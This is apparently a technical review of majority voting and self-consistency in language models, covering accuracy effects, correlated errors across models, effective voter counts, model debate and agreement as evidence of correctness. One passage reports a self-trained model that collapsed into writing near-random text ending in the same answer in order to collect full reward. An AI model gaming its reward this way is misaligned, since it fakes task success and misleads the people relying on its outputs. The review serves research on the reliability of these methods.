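A fall in average accuracy is stronger evidence against voting than a high count of harmed questions, because it means the losses outweigh the gains. Chen and colleagues found such falls in 2024 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. They used four sets of multiple-choice questions: high-school physics, the misconceptions test TruthfulQA, GPQA, and AVeriTeC, which asks whether evidence supports a claim. They averaged each result over 1,000 runs.

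On 500 claims from AVeriTeC, average accuracy rose and then fell as the number of model calls increased from 2 to 1,000. As the theory predicts, accuracy rose steadily on right-mode questions, where the model's most likely answer is correct, and fell steadily on wrong-mode questions, where it is incorrect. For one wrong-mode claim, GPT-3.5 gave the correct label 34% of the time and a particular wrong label 56% of the time. For one right-mode claim, it gave the correct label 67% of the time.

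They then fitted a curve to the results for six vote sizes between 2 and 100. The curve closely predicted accuracy at other sizes, which suggests that a developer with an answer key for some typical questions could find the most accurate vote size without testing every one.

Chen and colleagues also tested a version of voting in which they first asked the model to discard answers it judged wrong. On AVeriTeC, the accuracy of this version also rose and then fell. On the physics questions, its accuracy fell and then rose, while that of plain voting rose and then fell.

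Bahuguna looked for the same pattern in Qwen's results on GPQA Diamond. The questions varied widely in difficulty, with Qwen's single-sample accuracy at most 5% or at least 95% on 45 of the 198. But its average accuracy on the held-out questions changed by only about half a percentage point as the number of votes grew, with no clear peak. At every vote size, gains on some questions roughly cancelled losses on others.

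### Tests where voting raises the average

The Qwen model that gained 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond gained more on mathematics. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) reports the accuracy of three sizes of Qwen2.5 on MATH-500, with one sample and with a vote over 16 samples.

| Model | One sample | Vote over 16 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 44.1% | 55.8% | 11.7 points |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 55.7% | 69.3% | 13.6 points |
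| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.9% | 74.4% | 6.5 points |

Each gain required about 16 times as many generated tokens. After voting, the 7B model was still wrong on about 26% of the problems, so by Bahuguna's count, voting would harm at most about a quarter of them. This figure is lower mainly because the test was easier for this model.

Question format may matter too. GPQA questions have only four options, and the wrong ones are written to be plausible. Most MATH-500 problems ask for a number or an expression, so wrong answers can vary more.

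*GitOfThoughts* (2026) compares voting with other ways of helping Qwen2.5-7B on the same 500 problems. Voting over five samples raised accuracy by 3.4 points, a statistically significant gain. Adding worked solutions to the prompt produced no statistically significant gain, whether they were three fixed examples or came from a search for similar problems.

Voting can also help when a question requires little reasoning. Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026), in *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, divided the general-knowledge test MMLU into questions that need symbolic reasoning and questions that mainly need a remembered fact. They checked the division against the mathematics test GSM8K and the medical test MedMCQA, and found matching patterns in the results. Having the model write out its reasoning helped mainly on the symbolic questions, but voting improved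 accuracy on both kinds.

The original argument for voting assumed that a question can be reasoned through in several ways that lead to the correct answer, which may not be true of a question that only requires recalling a fact. Voting can still help on such a question if the correct answer is the one the model gives most often. With voting, GPT-4o reached 89% on MMLU, the best result for that model at the time.

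### Stronger models on easier tests

Stronger models often score so highly on standard tests that voting has few errors to correct. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, tested eight reasoning models on the entrance examination for American law schools. Each model answered every question five times, and Ku compared the first answer with the majority answer. The table covers 1,037 questions from ten past examinations and includes each model's accuracy in a separate run with one answer per question.

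| Model | Separate run | First of five | Vote over five | Questions gained | Questions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 97.3% | 99.0% | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.0% | 13 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.6% | 97.6% | 98.6% | 14 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 9 | 2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.2% | 98.4% | 14 | 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 94.5% | 94.9% | 11 | 7 |
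| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 58.7% | 62.6% | 98 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B | 63.2% | 63.9% | 68.9% | 99 | 48 |

Ku concludes that the leading models repeat their errors in all five samples, so voting cannot correct them. The results on a newer 77-question exam fit this conclusion. Voting did not change the scores of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or DeepSeek-R1, and it corrected only one or two answers for each of the other three large models.

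Ku's description fits the larger set less well. GPT-5's first answer was wrong on about 28 questions, and voting corrected 18 of them, so at most ten of the original errors can have appeared in all five samples. The description applies better to the errors that remained after voting.

Ku also calls the gains too small to matter in practice, since none of the six large models improved by as much as two points. But GPT-5's improvement looks much larger as a share of its errors, because the vote removed almost two-thirds of them.

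But some of that improvement may come from a difference between the voting experiment and the separate run. In the separate run, with a single answer per question, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, almost the same as its vote. The votes of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were also within 0.2 points of their separate runs. Their first answers in the voting experiment were unusually poor by comparison. The gains for Kimi K2 Thinking and the two small models remain when the separate run is the baseline.

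The two small models gained the most questions and also lost the most. DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B gained 98 and lost 58, a net gain of 40 that raised its score by 3.9 points. As with Qwen on GPQA Diamond, the average changed only modestly even though many answers changed in both directions.

When Loo tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on MATH-500, accuracy rose up to about ten samples, levelled off, and then fell slightly beyond 15. Loo suggests that extra samples add stray errors to problems the model had already solved. A few stray errors would rarely change the result of a plain majority vote, but Loo used a second model to pick the final answers, and it may have done worse with more text to read. The changes were also tiny. Flash-Lite's 0.4-point gain on HotpotQA amounts to one question out of 250.

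Voting between different models can also have no effect. *Scaling Reasoning Depth Reveals Three Tiers of Failure in Multi-Model Mathematical Deduction* reports that a majority vote across several models corrected none of the errors in its data set. Some errors arose because answers were cut short, and others because the models made the same reasoning mistakes.

### Did voting make Claude Opus 4.5 worse?

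*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) tested the four newest models in these experiments. In January 2026, Mehta gave them 100 grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and compared one sample with votes over five and twenty samples.

| Model | One sample | Vote over 5 | Vote over 20 | Gained at 20 | Lost at 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78.0% | 90.0% | 86.0% | 18 | 10 |
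| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.0% | 74.3% | 74.3% | 14 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.0% | 12 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.0% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 2 | 2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model whose accuracy fell below its single-sample score, and the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.581). Of the eight comparisons with a single sample, only GPT-5.2's gain with five votes was significant (p = 0.031), and one result at that level is not surprising among eight tests.

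Mehta suggests that Claude was "overthinking", and that producing several lines of reasoning led it to doubt answers it had first got right. That explanation does not fit the procedure, because the model wrote each sample separately, without access to the others.

Mehta's other measurements point to a problem with the data. For each sample, Mehta checked whether the model gave a different answer when told to skip the reasoning. Claude did so for 27% of samples in the one-sample condition, 89% in the five-sample condition and 66% in the twenty-sample condition. Because this is measured per sample, collecting more samples should not change the average much, so the jump from 27% to 89% suggests that something else differed between the conditions. Also, a score of 74.3% is impossible on exactly 100 questions, so the figures for Claude cannot all describe the same full set.

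The low scores of three of the models are also suspicious. GPT-5.2's 78% on these problems is only slightly higher than the 74.4% that PaLM-540B reached by voting in 2022. Mehta limited each response to 1,024 tokens and extracted the final answer with a program that took the last number in the response if it found no standard phrase. Some of the recorded errors may therefore be correct solutions that were cut off or that the program misread. If so, voting partly changed how often the program found the right number, and the experiment cannot show whether voting makes Claude Opus 4.5 less accurate.

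## Why wrong answers agree, within one model and between models

Wang and colleagues expected a model's wrong answers to differ from one another, but on a wrong-mode question enough of them match to outnumber the correct ones. The cause could be a misconception in the text the model learned from, a wrong answer that looks right, a tendency to choose options in a certain position, or later training that made the model's answers less varied. Some of these causes can also lead different models to the same wrong answer, which limits how much a panel of models can improve on a single model.

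### Possible causes within one model

If many people have written that goldfish have a three-second memory, a model trained on their writing may repeat the claim in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call this kind of mistake a *self-consistent error*. When a model's greedy answer was wrong, they drew 15 more samples and counted the error as self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the greedy answer. On trivia and science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

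Tan and colleagues suggest that misconceptions in the training data may cause the pattern, but they did not test that explanation. The pattern would also appear if larger models varied less from sample to sample, so that each remaining error was more likely to repeat.

A question can make one wrong answer more likely than the others, as when a multiple-choice question includes a tempting wrong option. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 ten-option questions that all 37 of its models had answered wrongly. If the models had chosen at random, the most popular wrong option would have received about 23% of the answers. Its actual share ranged fairly evenly from about 23% to 100%.

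A quirk of one model cannot explain agreement among 37 models, so the questions or the shared training text must contribute. The answer key may also be wrong for some of the 160 questions. Open-ended problems can have tempting wrong answers too, such as 40 in the Henry problem.

A model that tends to pick the first option would repeat some wrong answers without any underlying misconception. A shuffling experiment by Ding, cited by Althoubi (2026) in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, suggests that position explains some agreement on multiple-choice tests. Position cannot explain agreement on problems without options.

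After models have learned from text, developers also train them to follow instructions and solve problems. Althoubi describes a 2026 study by Saha and colleagues in which training on problems with checkable answers reduced the variety of reasoning that models explored. Saha and colleagues kept only correct solutions, so their result does not show that wrong answers became more alike.

### Training a model on its own majority answers

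Some training methods reward agreement directly. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The program normally needs an answer key, but Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the model's own majority answer instead. They sampled 32 solutions to each mathematics problem and gave each solution a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 if it didn't.

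*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this kind of reward drives the probability of the modal answer toward 1, whether or not that answer is correct. The accuracy of a single answer would rise from 35% to 100% on question A and fall from 35% to 0% on question B. A single answer after training would therefore be as accurate as a vote over a very large number of samples before training. Voting after training would add nothing, because all the samples would be the same.

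Shafayat and colleagues used this method to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems, and each time its peak accuracy on separate competition problems was roughly double its starting accuracy. On two of the sets, the gain matched that of training with the real answers. On DAPO, a larger and harder set, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which earned the full reward.

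*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from another model trained this way. The model answered 0 to both a question about a sugar solution and one about a spinning wheel, although its written reasoning contained the correct answer to each.

Shafayat and colleagues prevented or delayed the collapse by stopping training when accuracy on a small set of problems with known answers began to fall, by taking the majority answers from the original model throughout, or by training only on easier problems. The second method keeps the training targets fixed, but they remain wrong wherever the original model's most common answer is wrong.

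Test-time reinforcement learning, which Zuo and colleagues proposed at about the same time, applies this training to the same questions the model has to answer. Shafayat and colleagues tried it on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition. Accuracy stayed high, and a vote over 32 samples did slightly better than before, but for nearly every problem the model ended up giving the same answer each time. If that answer is wrong, the model no longer gives the correct one, even if it occasionally did before.

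### One model with reasoning on and off

Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one does not isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two usually differ in training and size as well. Althoubi avoided this by using Qwen3, which has a "thinking" mode that users can switch on or off without changing its parameters. Althoubi tested the versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters on five sets of questions, drawing eight samples per question in each mode. The total was 74,944 samples, including those from four other models used for comparison.

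The main measure was the *collision index*, the probability that two wrong samples, drawn at random from those for one question, give the same answer. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the answer $a$, it is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose three of eight samples are correct and five are wrong. If four of the wrong samples agree and the fifth differs, the index is $(4\times3)/(5\times4) = 0.6$, and the wrong answer wins the vote by four to three. If only two of the wrong samples agree and the other three all differ, the index is $(2\times1)/(5\times4) = 0.1$, and the correct answer wins by three to two.

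The table shows the average index for questions with at least two wrong samples.

| Test | 8B, thinking off | 8B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
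| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. If the comparisons were independent and a rise were as likely as a fall, the chance of ten rises would be 1 in 1,024. But they are not fully independent, since they come from only two sets of parameters.

The model also made fewer mistakes with thinking on, and the questions it still got wrong may have been those with the most plausible wrong answers. On MATH-500, the smaller version had at least two wrong samples on 117 problems with thinking off, but on only 25 with thinking on. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions where both modes had at least two wrong samples. One of the ten comparisons had too few such questions, but in the other nine the index was again higher with thinking on, by a median of 0.12. Most of these differences are individually too uncertain to rule out zero, so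 the evidence is that all nine have the same sign.

Althoubi also counted distinct answers. On MATH-500, turning on thinking reduced the number from 522 to 339 for the smaller version. This is weaker evidence, because a model that makes fewer mistakes will produce fewer different answers anyway.

A preference for certain option positions would not explain these results, because the index rose on open-ended mathematics as well as on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi suggests that these results explain why Bahuguna found that agreement poorly predicts when voting helps. They can explain at most part of that finding, because the two models Bahuguna tested have no thinking mode.

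### What concentrated errors cost a vote

If wrong answers become more alike, voting should help less on the questions a model often gets wrong. But thinking also reduced the number of those questions. Althoubi counted the questions on which fewer than half of the samples were correct, since a vote almost always succeeds on the others. The count includes questions with no correct samples, which no vote can get right. The average share of questions counted fell from 36.9% with thinking off to 13.6% with it on, and the share fell in all ten comparisons.

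When some but fewer than half of the samples were correct, the vote was still correct 9.8% of the time for the four reasoning models and 14.4% for the four without reasoning. We would expect a lower rate for the reasoning models if their errors were more concentrated on the same wrong answers, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

The two effects roughly cancelled on MATH-500. Voting over eight samples removed about 25% of the errors found in single samples, both for the reasoning models and for the others. The average gain in accuracy was smaller for the reasoning models, at 1.1 points compared with 3.5, because they had far fewer errors to correct.

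Althoubi then gave some samples more weight in the vote, based on signs of confidence such as the probabilities the model assigned to its tokens, the length of its response and how often it hedged. Seven weighting methods were tried with eight models on five tests, making 280 combinations. None was significantly more accurate than a plain vote after correction for the number of comparisons. Five reached the usual 5% threshold before correction, fewer than the 14 that chance might produce.

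Weighting rarely changes which answer wins. If four samples give 40 and three give 25, the three must have an average weight more than a third higher than that of the four to reverse the result. In Althoubi's data, the weighted and plain votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so it may have a small benefit that these tests could not detect. Althoubi used only eight samples per question and did not test methods that discard low-confidence samples before voting.

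In the smaller Qwen3 model, higher confidence, measured by the probability of the final answer, went with correct answers when thinking was off and with wrong answers when it was on. Althoubi's explanation is that a long chain of reasoning commits the model to an answer, so the final probability reflects the strength of that commitment.

### Does longer reasoning make answers more variable?

Other experiments seem to show the opposite. Althoubi discusses a 2025 study in which Ghosal and colleagues made models continue reasoning past their normal stopping point. The answers became more varied and less accurate. The *Hot Mess* study also found more inconsistency in the samples that happened to contain longer reasoning.

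These studies made different comparisons. Althoubi switched reasoning on or off, Ghosal and colleagues extended it past the point where it would normally stop, and *Hot Mess* used natural differences in its length. A model could converge on an answer during normal reasoning and then become less certain of it when forced to continue.

Ghosal and colleagues measured the spread of all answers, right and wrong, while the collision index measures agreement only among the wrong ones. Suppose all eight samples are correct at first, and with extra reasoning three of them switch to the same wrong answer. The answers are now more varied overall, but the wrong ones agree perfectly, so the collision index is 1. The findings are therefore compatible, and none of them shows that longer reasoning generally makes voting better or worse.

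### How much agreement a fixed preference explains

A model might have a fixed preference for a wrong answer to a question, as on question B, so that independently drawn samples agree on it. Samples might also agree more than such a preference would predict. In *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the agreement the preference explains.

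They started with published answers from three GPT-4.1 models, collected in runs of 50 samples. For each run with a wrong majority, they used other runs on the same question to estimate how likely the model was to give the correct answer and each wrong one. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities, kept the simulated runs whose majority was wrong, and compared agreement in those runs with agreement in the real ones. For example, if agreement averaged 60% in the simulated runs and 75% in the real ones, the model's preference for certain answers would explain 80% of the real agreement.

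On GPQA Diamond, the preference explained 81–93% of the agreement. On AIME problems, which have no options to choose from, it explained 59–78%. A simulation that spread the wrong answers evenly explained only 34–55%. Zhang and colleagues also gave the model the same preference among the option letters on every GPQA question, which explained slightly more than the even spread. This suggests that most of the agreement on wrong answers came from preferences specific to each question, and little from a general preference for one letter.

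They then collected their own samples from five models with public parameters, using a fixed prompt and runs of 32 samples. The preference explained 100–106% of the agreement in all ten combinations of model and test. (Values above 100% arise because a preference estimated from a few runs looks more concentrated than it really is.)

The comparison cannot separate the effect of the model family from that of the sampling procedure, so it does not establish that GPT-4.1 has a source of shared error that the other models lack. All the GPT-4.1 answers came from 53 people, mostly students on one course, who each wrote their own prompts, whereas every other result used a fixed procedure. A preference estimated from one person's prompt may not match the preference under another's. When Zhang and colleagues let the preference vary between runs, the simulation produced more than enough agreement to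 match the AIME results.

The results for the five other models are what conditional independence predicts, with an answer's probability alone determining how often it repeats. A wrong answer with a probability close to 1 is then enough to explain a self-consistent error. The simulations don't show where that probability comes from.

### How many independent voters a panel contains

Asking several models could help if they prefer different wrong answers. To see how much a panel adds, let $Y_i$ be 1 if model $i$ is wrong on a randomly chosen question and 0 if it is right. Suppose that every model has the same error rate, so each $Y_i$ has the same variance $\sigma^2$, and that every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives the variance of the average of $n$ such marks by adding up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances:

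$$\text{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2} = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{n}$$

More models shrink only the last term, so the variance cannot fall below $\rho\sigma^2$. The average of $m$ independent marks would have a variance of $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voters, by the same formula that Mouzouni applies to correlated samples:

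$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

Ten models with a correlation of 0.6 count as $10/6.4$, or about 1.6 independent models. At that correlation, an unlimited number of models would count as only about 1.7.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* applies the formula to nine models from seven families, which judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

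The effective number of independent models can be even lower. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the errors of Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek in predicting the direction of share prices had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to 1.03 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 59.9% of the time, about as often as a single model, while independent models would have reached 64.9%. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that five models provided about 1.6 independent evaluations.

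Errors are correlated partly because some questions are harder than others. In the earlier mixed set, with accuracies of 0.85 and 0.40, the errors of any two samples have a correlation of 0.22, so ten samples would count as about 3.4 independent ones. In the nine-judge study, shared difficulty explained little of the correlation. When the researcher shuffled each model's errors among items on which people disagreed to a similar extent, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06. The shuffling controls only for what people find difficult, which may not be what models find difficult.

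### What the effective number leaves out

The formula describes the variance of an average, so it does not determine the accuracy of a majority vote. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) adds that it gives the exact ratio of variances only if the models' errors have equal variances.

In one common model of correlated errors, the accuracy of a vote also has a ceiling. Each voter has a hidden score with a normal distribution and makes an error when the score falls below a threshold. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) shows that if the scores have a correlation of $\rho$ and each voter has an error rate $e$ below one half, the error rate of a very large vote approaches

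$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(e)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With voters who are each right 70% of the time and a correlation of 0.6, even an unlimited panel is right only about 75% of the time. Here $\rho$ is the correlation between hidden scores, which is usually higher than the correlation between right-or-wrong marks.

Without such a model, pairwise correlations don't fully determine how errors are distributed across a group of language models. Suppose three language models are each wrong half the time, and their errors are uncorrelated in every pair. The table shows two ways this can happen, each with four equally likely outcomes.

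| Possible outcomes | All three wrong | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|
| None wrong, or any two wrong | 0% | 25% |
| All wrong, or any one wrong | 25% | 75% |

The error rates and pairwise correlations are identical, but the majority is right three times as often in one case as in the other.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, focuses on how often all the models are wrong on the same question. Any system that returns one of the models' answers must fail on those questions, whether it votes or tries to pick the best model for each one. All 67 models, which came from 21 providers and included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were wrong on 17 of 330 MATH-500 problems (5.2%), so no way of choosing among their answers could exceed 94.8% accuracy on that set. A standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on only about 2% of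 problems. The measured rate is uncertain because it rests on 17 problems.

### Which models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of models' errors. It compares published answers to multiple-choice questions from 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on the Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on Helm, averaged across pairs of models, and 42% of the time on Hugging Face. Random choices would match a third of the time on Helm and about 13% of the time on Hugging Face.

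This 60% is how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong, which is different from a correlation of 0.6 between their errors. Suppose two models are each wrong on 20% of questions, independently, so that both are wrong on 4%. Even if they choose the same option on 60% of those questions, the correlation between their errors is zero. The result of a vote depends both on how often models are wrong on the same questions and on how often their wrong answers match, since wrong votes that split among several options may not win.

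Models matched more often when they had the same developer or underlying architecture. More accurate models also matched more often, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, agreement was 5.5 points higher with a one-standard-deviation increase in one model's accuracy, and 2.2 points higher when the models had the same developer. On Hugging Face, sharing a developer or an architecture was associated with a larger difference in agreement than accuracy was.

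Part of the link with accuracy could come from how agreement is measured. Two accurate models are both wrong mainly on questions that mislead most models or have an incorrect answer key, and their answers would be likely to match on those questions.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity across all questions instead. Their index compares the observed agreement between two models, $c_{\text{obs}}$, with the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, $c_{\text{exp}}$:

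$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models are each right on 90% of four-option questions. If they were independent, they would both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 0.3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.813. If they actually agree on 90% of questions, the index is about 0.46. The full version of the index uses the probabilities the models assign to every option, so two models that narrowly prefer different answers still count as similar.

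Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. The index was higher among more accurate models. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain much of the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. This fits the idea that later training makes models more alike, but the comparison does not show that this training is the cause.

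Newer models from different developers still share many errors. Among 15 models from 2026 and the year or so before, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.46 between families on a mixture of tests. On a harder one, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

Choosing models from different families may therefore help less than people expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the shared rate is

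$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In one test, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. If both models in a pair had a 20% error rate, this would lower the rate at which both were wrong from 9.8% to 8.2%. The measured rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9%, because error rates also differed between pairs. With another method of reading the models' judgments, the rate was slightly higher for pairs from different families. Choosing a more accurate second model can reduce shared errors more than choosing one from a different family.

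Shared errors also affect how models grade each other, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading will mark the wrong answer as correct. When Goel and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B as a judge without an answer key, it accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

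Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the rankings were random. The 20% figure doesn't measure error alone, since accurate rankings would also lead every firm to reject the same unsuitable applicants.

### Why 60% and 9.6% can both be right

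Tan and colleagues describe self-consistent errors as mostly specific to one model, because Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the two papers' percentages have different denominators and different standards for a match.

| | Kim and colleagues | Tan and colleagues |
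|---|---|---|
| Questions included | Both models are wrong | Qwen repeats a wrong answer in every sample |
| What counts as a match | The same wrong option, given once | The same wrong answer, given by Llama in every sample |
| Type of answer | Multiple choice | Free text |

The 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that Llama answered correctly. Suppose Llama was wrong on 40% of these questions, gave the same wrong answer as Qwen on 60% of those, and repeated that answer in every sample on 40% of those matches. The overlap would be $0.4 \times 0.6 \times 0.4$, or 9.6%, even though the models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong. These three figures are invented, but they show that the published results need not conflict. Free-text questions also allow many more wrong answers than four-option multiple-choice questions, so a match is less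 likely.

If one model is known to repeat an error, another model will often answer differently, judging by the 9.6% figure, although that figure comes from a single pair of models. Two models that are both wrong may well agree, as the 60% figure shows.

### Discussion among models

Models that read each other's answers before voting depend on one another even more. Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small models changed their stated probability that a claim was true after reading another model's view. The new probabilities sometimes fell outside the range of the starting ones, which cannot happen with ordinary averaging, and an exchange could raise the average probability even when the claim was false.

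If the average starts at 30% and each round of discussion raises it by just one percentage point, it reaches 100% after 70 rounds. Dhayalkar used the measured responses to simulate groups of 10,000 copies of a model. For four of the eight models, the group ended up giving false claims a high probability, and the pattern of connections between the copies made almost no difference.

The largest of these models had 9 billion parameters, and a short debate between stronger models could also spread a correct argument. But repeated discussion can turn a correct majority into a wrong one. Independent sampling does not carry this risk, because more samples can only reveal which answer the model already tends to give.

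## What agreement among answers proves

If a model gives the same answer in all fifteen samples, that answer is almost certainly its most likely one. An answer with a probability below 0.82 would appear fifteen times in a row about 5% of the time or less. This calculation is the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so agreement directly shows what the model tends to say. It is evidence that the answer is correct only if the model's samples agree more often on right answers than on wrong ones.

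### Agreement as evidence

Bayes's theorem gives the size of this effect. Let $R$ mean that the vote is right, $W$ that it is wrong, and $H$ that agreement is high, for example at least 80%. Then

$$\frac{P(R \mid H)}{P(W \mid H)} = \frac{P(R)}{P(W)} \times \frac{P(H \mid R)}{P(H \mid W)}$$

The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*. If high agreement is twice as common among right votes as among wrong ones, seeing it doubles the odds that a vote is right, so a probability of 1/2 becomes 2/3. If high agreement is equally common among both, the ratio is 1, and seeing it doesn't change the odds that a vote is right, even when the samples are unanimous.

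People often confuse three claims about agreement. The first is that a particular high-agreement vote is correct. The second is that agreement *ranks* questions, meaning that votes with more agreement are right more often. The third is that the share of matching samples is a *calibrated* probability, meaning that votes with 80% agreement are right 80% of the time.

One of these claims can be true when another is false, as the earlier mixed set of two-option questions shows. The model is right with probability 0.85 on 60% of the questions and 0.40 on the rest. In a very large vote, agreement is 85% on the first group, where the majority answer is always right, and 60% on the second, where it is always wrong. Agreement ranks the questions perfectly, but neither percentage is close to the chance that the majority answer is right. If instead every majority answer had 60% agreement and 60% of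 those answers were right, agreement would be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

Ranking questions by agreement can also place a wrong answer above a right one. For example, a large vote might be right on question A with 35% agreement and wrong on question B with 45%.

### Ding's audit of GPT-4.1

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, examined 265,000 answers from the nano, mini and full versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Fifty-three students in a graduate computer-science course collected the answers as an assignment. Each student asked the same questions under two conditions, drawing 50 samples per question at temperature 1. Some compared nano with mini, others mini with and without chain-of-thought prompting, and the rest mini with the full GPT-4.1. The 394 questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, where every answer is a whole number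 from 0 to 999.

Ding calls GPT-4.1 a "frontier" model, but it dates from April 2025 and is no longer among the leading ones.

Agreement was positively related to correctness in all twelve combinations of model, condition and test. The rank correlations ranged from 0.20, for the full GPT-4.1 on GPQA, to 0.59, for GPT-4.1 mini on AIME. They remained clearly above zero when Ding allowed for differences between the people running the tests or between questions.

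These correlations look weaker than they are, because a vote can only be right or wrong. If half the votes are right and few are tied on agreement, even a perfect ranking gives a correlation of about 0.87. The AUROC is easier to interpret. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the score ranks answers no better than chance and 1 means a perfect ranking. Ding's lowest and highest correlations correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.62 and 0.86.

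The likelihood ratios in the table follow from Ding's GPQA figures. The table has three rows for mini because three groups tested it without chain-of-thought prompting.

| Model | Votes right overall | Votes right when agreement is at least 80% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 40% | 50% | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, group 1 | 51% | 57% | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, group 2 | 52% | 61% | 1.4 |
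| GPT-4.1 mini, group 3 | 52% | 64% | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with chain of thought | 58% | 72% | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 52% | 1.2 |

Out of 100 votes by the full GPT-4.1, 48 were right, and about 40 of those had high agreement, meaning at least 80%. Of the 52 wrong votes, about 37 also had high agreement. Votes with high agreement were therefore right 52% of the time, only slightly more than the 48% for all votes. For mini with chain of thought, high agreement was nearly twice as common among right votes as among wrong ones.

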